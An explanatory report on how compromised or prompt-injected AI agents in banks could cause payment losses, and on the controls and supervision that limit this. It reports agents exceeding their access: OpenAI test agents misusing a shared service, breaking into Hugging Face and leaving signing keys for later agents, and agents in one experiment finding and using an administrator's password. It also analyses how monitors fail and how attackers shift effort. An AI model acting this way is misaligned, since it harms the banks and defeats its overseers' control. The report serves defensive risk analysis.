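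The officials' reasoning also applies to shared credentials, but their tools may miss those credentials. A supplier register that lists 30 banks as customers of the same core banking company would not necessarily show that the company stores a working login to each bank's payment systems, or that one token issuer serves all 30.

### Reasons to expect less damage

Banks can often send urgent payments by hand. After it was attacked, ICBC reportedly had a messenger carry settlement details to its counterparties on a USB stick. Fedwire payments are heavily concentrated among large banks, so staff could prevent much of the shortage in the Eisenbach simulation by sending only the few largest payments. Sending payments by hand is far easier in an outage than when records are false, because staff need to know the correct amounts.

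Payment limits cap what a thief can take if the gateway enforces them and the agent cannot change them. Shared credentials require a higher limit. Suppose three agents each need to send up to $200 million a day. With separate accounts, an intruder who controls one agent can send at most $200 million. If they share one account, its limit has to be $600 million, and the intruder can use all of it. Limits also don't help a bank that can't send payments at all.

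Having several settlement networks offers some protection, since an intruder in one does not automatically control the others. But the networks can't easily replace one another. CHIPS, a private network for large dollar payments, and CLS, which settles currency trades, both use netting to reduce the cash banks need. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if such a network failed and banks moved its payments to Fedwire, they would have to send extra payments worth about three times their daily reserves on average. Separate networks also offer less protection if an agent's account can reach several of them.

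In *Cyber Runs* (2019), Duffie and Younger asked whether a cyberattack could set off a run, in which creditors rush to withdraw their money. They found that 12 systemically important US institutions held enough easily sold assets to survive a severe run by their large creditors, and could also borrow from the Federal Reserve. They still worried that investment funds and other nonbank firms might stop sending money through their usual banks, which could harm the wider economy, and suggested an emergency payment service for these firms.

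Evidence from the early pandemic also suggests that central-bank money helps limit the damage. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) estimate that an attack on one of the five largest banks would have had about 50% more impact in February and March 2020 than in the rest of that year. The estimated impact fell in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve supplied large amounts of cash. The timing doesn't prove that the cash caused the drop, but it fits the simulation, in which banks with more reserves can better withstand missing payments.

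Such lending works best when the problem is a delay. The Fed can lend a bank the $6 billion it expected but didn't receive, and the bank can repay the loan when the money arrives. If the records are false, the Fed can still supply cash, but it cannot tell two banks which of them is right about what they owe each other. It would also have to lend without knowing which of the borrower's claims on other banks were genuine.

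## What reduces the exposure, and what do banks and supervisors do now?

Central-bank lending can't repair false records, so banks have more to gain from limiting what a compromised agent can do. Each available control has drawbacks and blocks only some of an intruder's paths.

### One identity for each agent

In the six-agent example, separate credentials cut the measure by 78%. A bank also needs to give an agent its own account to set a payment limit for that agent, read its log or shut it off without stopping the others.

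Giving each agent its own identity mainly adds administrative work. Someone has to own each identity, choose its permissions and delete it when the agent is retired. A bank that runs 500 agents and spends an hour reviewing each one's permissions every six months would need 1,000 hours a year, about half of one person's working time. Such reviews would miss agents that exist for only an afternoon. For those, the platform has to create and delete identities automatically, and staff have to review the template for the identities instead of each one.

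Giving each agent its own login achieves little if a tool server uses the same stored authorization for every caller. The bank has to pass each agent's identity through to the system that carries out the request. Separate identities also don't reduce the risk from a shared model or prevent one agent from persuading another to act for it.

### Short-lived tokens that only one program can use

Unlike a bearer token, a bound token works only for the program that received it. The program signs each request with a private key that it never sends. The receiving system checks the signature against the token, so a thief who copies only the token from a log file can't use it.

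When an agent acts quickly, binding its token matters more than giving the token a short life. A thief who steals a 15-minute token at a random moment has 7.5 minutes left on average, enough to make 375 payments at 50 a minute. A short life helps more against slow thefts, but only if the thief can't renew the token. The export of customer records through Drift, for example, lasted at least ten days.

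Every receiving system must be able to check the signature, but many old banking systems accept only a password. A bank can put a gateway in front of such a system to exchange the bound token for the password. The gateway then holds many passwords and becomes a target itself.

Binding also doesn't help when hostile text takes over the agent. The intruder doesn't need to steal the token, because the agent itself makes the intruder's requests and signs them with its genuine key.

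### Delegation that can only narrow

When one agent delegates work to another, it often passes on more authority than the work requires. *Bounded Agents*, by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, describes a system that prevents this with a rule enforced by software outside the model. The sub-agent gets only the permissions that the delegating agent has and the sub-agent's own role allows. Any combination of actions forbidden to the delegating agent is also forbidden to the sub-agent.

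Suppose an orchestrator is permitted to use customer records, the payments queue and the ledger, and it gives a task to a sub-agent whose role covers the ledger and the settlement gateway. The ledger is the only system both are permitted to use, so the sub-agent can reach a total weight of 5 instead of 15. The rule would also have stopped the gateway agent from lending its access to the records agent in the earlier example, because their permissions don't overlap.

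The session also has a damage budget. Each resource has a damage rating, and an agent may use a resource only if its rating fits within the remaining budget. The budget's ceiling can fall but not rise as work passes down the chain, and whatever the agents above a sub-agent have already used counts against its budget.

Muruaga proves that no agent in the chain can reach anything that the agent before it could not. An agent can reach only the permitted resources that fit its remaining budget. A sub-agent's permissions are a subset of the delegating agent's, and its remaining budget is no larger. The theorem covers each agent separately, so it doesn't limit the total damage from ten sub-agents working in parallel unless they all draw on one shared budget.

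Muruaga tested the system by assuming that an attacker had already fooled the model and inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run. In four simulated workplaces, attempts to send data out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the checks and never with them. Checking each action against the declared task cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

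The checks took less than a millisecond, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. A bank might accept that drop for an agent that handles payments but not for one that summarises documents.

The remaining manipulation is a concern for payments because the system doesn't check details such as the destination account, so it could permit a payment to the wrong one. It also depends on the identity service and the enforcing gateway being sound. An old static key that opens the ledger directly would bypass both.

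### Boundaries between groups of services

Boundaries limit the damage when an intruder compromises the service that issues credentials. Taipale and Lainio describe setting these boundaries as two connected choices. The bank decides which services share an issuer, and which services within each group pass credentials to others.

A boundary alone may not lower the expected loss. Suppose one issuer serves all six services in the earlier example, with a total weight of 26, and has a 0.01 chance of compromise. It adds 0.26 to the measure. If the bank splits the services into two groups with weights of 20 and 6, each with its own issuer and the same 0.01 chance of compromise, the issuers add 0.20 and 0.06, again 0.26 in total. The split does reduce the largest weight exposed by compromising a single issuer, from 26 to 20.

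The expected loss can fall because services in smaller groups pass on fewer credentials. Suppose an issuer can serve at most three services directly. In one group of six, the other three services have to get their credentials from services that already have them, and an intruder who compromises a service that passes credentials on can reach the services below it. Even if the three services below are the least valuable, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, this adds 0.06 to the expected loss. In two groups of three, no service has to pass credentials on.

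In 195 of 230 small synthetic cases, choosing the boundaries and the credential chains together gave lower measured exposure than choosing the boundaries first. The difference was greatest when credentials passed down long chains. In a larger test based on records of real service traffic, designs with several groups had up to 36% lower expected loss than a single group while staying within a limit on delay. That test used invented compromise probabilities and weights.

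An agent that an attacker is likely to compromise should not issue credentials for valuable services. For example, a document agent that reads invoices from strangers would be a poor choice to orchestrate the gateway agent.

Each call that crosses a boundary needs extra authentication. With new cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, this took between 0.03 and 15.6 milliseconds per call, depending mainly on the network. An inquiry with 20 crossings would take at most about 0.3 seconds longer. That delay is small for an agent whose language model may need seconds to choose each step, but it matters much more for card payments and other high-speed services.

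Because a shared issuer bypasses these boundaries, Taipale and Lainio also require a list of which services accept which issuer's tokens.

### Approval of new tools

Approving each new tool before agents can use it keeps the attack graph up to date, but it takes a lot of staff time. At BNY, 20,000 employees build agents. If each wanted one new tool a month and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 10,000 hours a month, the work of about 60 full-time staff.

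A bank could reduce this by reviewing only tools that bring a new credential or reach a new system, since these add edges to the attack graph. That review would miss a tool that lets an agent read more of a system it already uses, which is how the agents in Kaya and colleagues' experiment found an administrator's password. It would also miss what an agent does with a shell, so the bank must also limit the machine's keys and network access.

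### Shutdown, with something to take over

Shutting off a compromised agent stops further harm, but it also stops the agent's work. Suppose the payment-investigation agent closes 2,000 inquiries a day and a trained employee closes 40. Replacing the agent would take 50 trained employees, whom the bank may have moved to other jobs. Without a fallback, staff will be reluctant to shut the agent off. OpenAI let its test continue for about a week after staff saw the agents misusing a shared service.

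The fallback has to be independent of whatever failed. A second agent that uses the same service account can't start once the bank has cancelled that account, and one that runs on the same model may be manipulated by the same hostile text. For urgent work, such as fraud alerts, the bank may need to keep a simpler rule-based program ready.

Shutting down an agent also has to cover what it left behind. At OpenAI, later agents recovered signing keys that earlier ones had stored. A bank would need to find the agent's scheduled jobs, stored files, new accounts and sub-agents, and it could do this quickly only if its logs record which agent took each action.

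### Can monitoring lower the worst losses?

Nagaraj and Lee extend their argument about monitoring and irreversible actions to a whole fleet. In their model, only two things lower the fleet's worst losses: taking the authority to act away from agents, or reducing the number of agents that depend on the same thing. They derive a floor F, the tail loss per agent that remains however large the fleet is:

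F = θφ₀ + θ × g × (φ − φ₀) × (1 − c) × p / (1 − τ)

Here θ is the loss from one irreversible action, and g is the share of agents exposed to a common fault, such as a flaw in a shared model. The fault occurs with probability p. When it does, an exposed agent takes the harmful action with probability φ, compared with φ₀ at other times. Prevention, c, is the fraction of that extra chance, φ − φ₀, that the bank has removed by limiting what agents can do. The tail loss covers the worst 1 − τ share of outcomes, and the formula holds when p is no larger than 1 − τ.

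Suppose θ is 100, φ₀ is 0.001, φ is 0.501 and p is 0.01, and the tail covers the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

| Design | Exposed share (g) | Prevention (c) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.6 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Half the exposed agents stop depending on the shared model | 0.3 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Half the extra chance removed | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| Nine-tenths of the extra chance removed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
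| Half the exposed agents moved and nine-tenths of the chance removed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Halving the exposed share has the same effect as removing half the extra chance because the formula multiplies g by 1 − c. The formula overstates the benefit in the second row, since agents that move to another model become exposed to that model's faults. It understates the benefit of prevention, because an agent that cannot release payments can't do so at ordinary times either, but the formula leaves φ₀ unchanged.

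Monitoring doesn't appear in the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume that it acts only after the irreversible action. They make the same assumption for a single agent, whose tail loss is then at least θ × min(1, p/(1 − τ)). They acknowledge that this single-agent result weakens if review can block some harmful actions before they happen.

Such review would have to stop about 98% of catastrophic actions to meet the bank's limit in the paper's example. The agent there has about a 0.6% chance per session of a catastrophic action that costs at least $50,000, and the bank will accept an average loss of $2,500 over the worst 1% of sessions. The formula gives a minimum of about $30,000 for that average, and the simulation, in which most catastrophes cost more than $50,000, gives about $148,000. If review blocked a fixed share of these actions, the average would fall in proportion, and going from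 $148,000 to $2,500 is a cut of about 98%.

Whether review can stop a payment depends on the type of payment. Fedwire transfers are final once they settle, and instant payments are usually final within seconds. Batch payments through the US Automated Clearing House (ACH) settle hours later or on the next business day, and the sender can reverse some errors for several days if the money is still in the receiving account. A bank can hold any of these payments in its own queue before sending them.

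The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows that review can intercept irreversible payments, though it worked less reliably there than Nagaraj and Lee's example would require. The thieves sent 35 false instructions for about $951 million, and the New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. The Fed stopped about 89% of the money, partly because a word in some instructions happened to match a name on a sanctions list. About $35 million of the $101 million was later recovered.

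A mandatory hold is close to prevention. If the gateway refuses to send a large payment until a person approves it, the agent can only request such payments and no longer has the authority to make them. An alarm that sounds while the payment goes out leaves that authority in place. It is therefore useful to distinguish controls by whether a payment can go ahead when nobody responds. A bank can't hold every payment, though, because holds take time and some payments have deadlines within the day.

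Nagaraj and Lee also argue that monitoring can push attackers towards whatever it doesn't cover. Their attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a watched route and an unwatched one. Suppose the two routes are equally rewarding at first, and doubling the effort on either raises its yield by about 41%. If monitoring then cuts the return on the watched route by 63%, the attacker raises the share of effort spent on the unwatched route from 50% to 88%. Harm through the unwatched route rises by a third, although total harm falls by a quarter.

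That result supports covering the gaps, not monitoring less. It also holds only if the attacker's effort stays the same, but a criminal who finds a bank less profitable may go elsewhere. The two economists also derive a level of attacker capability above which a bank should spend nothing on detection. Following this would be a mistake, because without logs a bank could not find the forgotten keys that its attack graph leaves out.

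Adding more AI monitors gives diminishing returns if they all run on one model. The formula (1 − r)/N + r gives the share of a single monitor's error variance that remains after averaging N monitors, where r is the correlation between their errors. With r at 0.3, ten monitors leave 37% of the variance, compared with 10% if their errors were independent, and no number of monitors can bring the share below 30%.

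### What banks do now

Large and mid-sized US banks began tightening controls on their own agents after OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face. The fullest account is a November 2026 Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, which relies on unnamed sources. Banks are giving agents fewer credentials, limiting which systems they can use, and blocking their access to passwords and activity records. They are also limiting how long an agent can run and how much work it can do.

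Several of these measures take authority away from agents, so they would reduce the harm even if nobody noticed the attack. Keeping passwords out of agents' reach would have prevented the 24 uses of an administrator's login in Kaya and colleagues' experiment. Time limits are weaker on their own, because an agent can leave notes or keys for the next one, as OpenAI's did.

Banks are also reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify the processes it created. They are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. One source said institutions need to record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it. If agents shared an account, it would be unclear which agent the first two records described unless the tool server also logged the caller.

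Two sources said that banks are bringing agents into their existing identity and access programs. This step is the most likely to uncover shared credentials, because these programs list accounts and their owners, but it would miss keys in files and logins stored at a vendor. The sources did not say how many banks had done this or how many shared accounts remained, and they did not mention moving agents to different models.

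Some of these limits existed before the incidents. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025, describes two types of agent at BNY. One wrote fixes for security flaws and asked a human manager to approve them, and the other validated payment instructions. JPMorgan Chase was deciding case by case how much access to give its agents. Three of Reuters' sources said banks had since tested, reinforced or extended existing controls.

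### Why each bank may do too little

A bank that prevents a compromise also protects the banks the compromise would have reached, but it pays the whole cost of prevention. Nagaraj and Lee show that each bank therefore chooses less prevention than would be best for the banks as a group. The BIS economists made a similar point about fixing shared code.

In the model, a compromise at one bank spreads to each connected bank with strength t, then to those banks' connections, and so on. Each additional step of prevention costs more than the last. When a bank chooses its level of prevention, it counts only its own losses, including any that come back to it through the network. The level that is best for all banks also takes into account the losses each bank passes on to others.

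Suppose one bank can pass a compromise to four others, which can't pass it any further, and t is 0.2. For each unit of risk the bank bears itself, it passes on 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 units. If its own losses justify a prevention level of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the best level for the group is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. For each of the other four banks, 0.5 is already the best level for the group.

In this model, a bank's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so a joint promise to improve security would not help, because each bank would still gain by doing less. The remedies are to cut the connections or to require a minimum level of security, set higher for banks that can pass a compromise to many others. By the same reasoning, a supplier that stores many banks' credentials would face the highest minimum.

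The model leaves out things that already make a bank pay for harm to others, such as lawsuits, contracts and lost business. These narrow the gap, but nobody has measured how much remains. A supervisor would also need to know how banks' systems connect in order to set the right minimum for each bank.

### What US supervisors ask

The main US guidance on banks' models doesn't cover AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on April 17, 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies said they would not criticise a bank for departing from it. They also planned to issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including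 agents.

Following the guidance would not reveal shared credentials even if it covered agents. It deals with whether a model is sound, how a bank uses it and how it performs over time, and a payments agent could pass a review of all three while sharing a login with two other agents.

On November 4, the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of generative and agentic AI. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The considerations for banks include limits on an AI system's permissions, human approval of important decisions, records that let staff reconstruct what the system did, and procedures for suspending it.

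The framework ties the level of control to the consequences of a mistake. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists factors that examiners may weigh, including whether an action is reversible, how independently the system acts and what it has permission to do. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Nagaraj and Lee also emphasize irreversible actions.

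According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework also covers some weaknesses specific to agents, including prompt injection. It notes that a single validation may not be enough for systems that change through updates or new prompts, and it addresses whether the people who oversee an AI system have the information, authority and practical ability to step in.

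An examiner who used the framework might find a shared credential, because if the bank can't reconstruct which of three agents read a customer's records, a shared account is the likely reason. But an examiner who reviewed each use separately could see three reasonable sets of permissions without noticing that they belong to the same account.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, so it doesn't oblige a bank to look for such accounts itself, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the framework's wording as largely permissive, with phrases about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC plans to update the framework. It doesn't apply to state-chartered banks, or to clearing houses such as DTCC's, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises.

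OCC and Federal Reserve examiners now also ask directly about AI in every routine examination, as Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz, citing Reuters. They have asked about its use in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening, mainly to gather facts. By October they were also asking whether banks could track and audit their agents' decisions. Asking which credentials more than one agent can use, and what each can reach, would be more revealing.

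### What EU rules would show

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and, unlike the OCC's framework, is binding. It covers banks, clearing houses and most other financial firms. It also requires firms to keep the supplier registers that the ESRB thinks may miss some dependencies.

Those registers list contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) services. A credential that a bank's own agents share involves no contract, so it would not appear in them.

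DORA's detailed technical standards on ICT risk come closer. Firms must limit generic and shared user accounts as far as possible and be able to identify which user did what. They must also review access rights at least once a year, and at least every six months for systems that support critical functions. A bank that applied these rules to software as strictly as to people would find the "payment inquiries" account at its next review. But the rule requiring a unique identity for each user refers to staff, which leaves room to treat an agent's account differently.

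Selected firms must run a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. Testers who started from a compromised agent would have a good chance of finding a shared account, since they would be looking for ways to reach other systems. EU authorities also oversee suppliers that many financial firms depend on, and named the first 19 in November 2025. The authorities could ask these suppliers how they store clients' credentials.

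Nagaraj and Lee propose that each bank keep a register of agents, ranked by how independently they act, how reversible their actions are and how much they can reach. The register would also list shared models, instructions and tool definitions. They don't include credentials, but a bank could add columns for each agent's credentials and the service that issues them. Sorting by those columns would show which agents share a login or an issuer, and supervisors could compare the issuers across banks.
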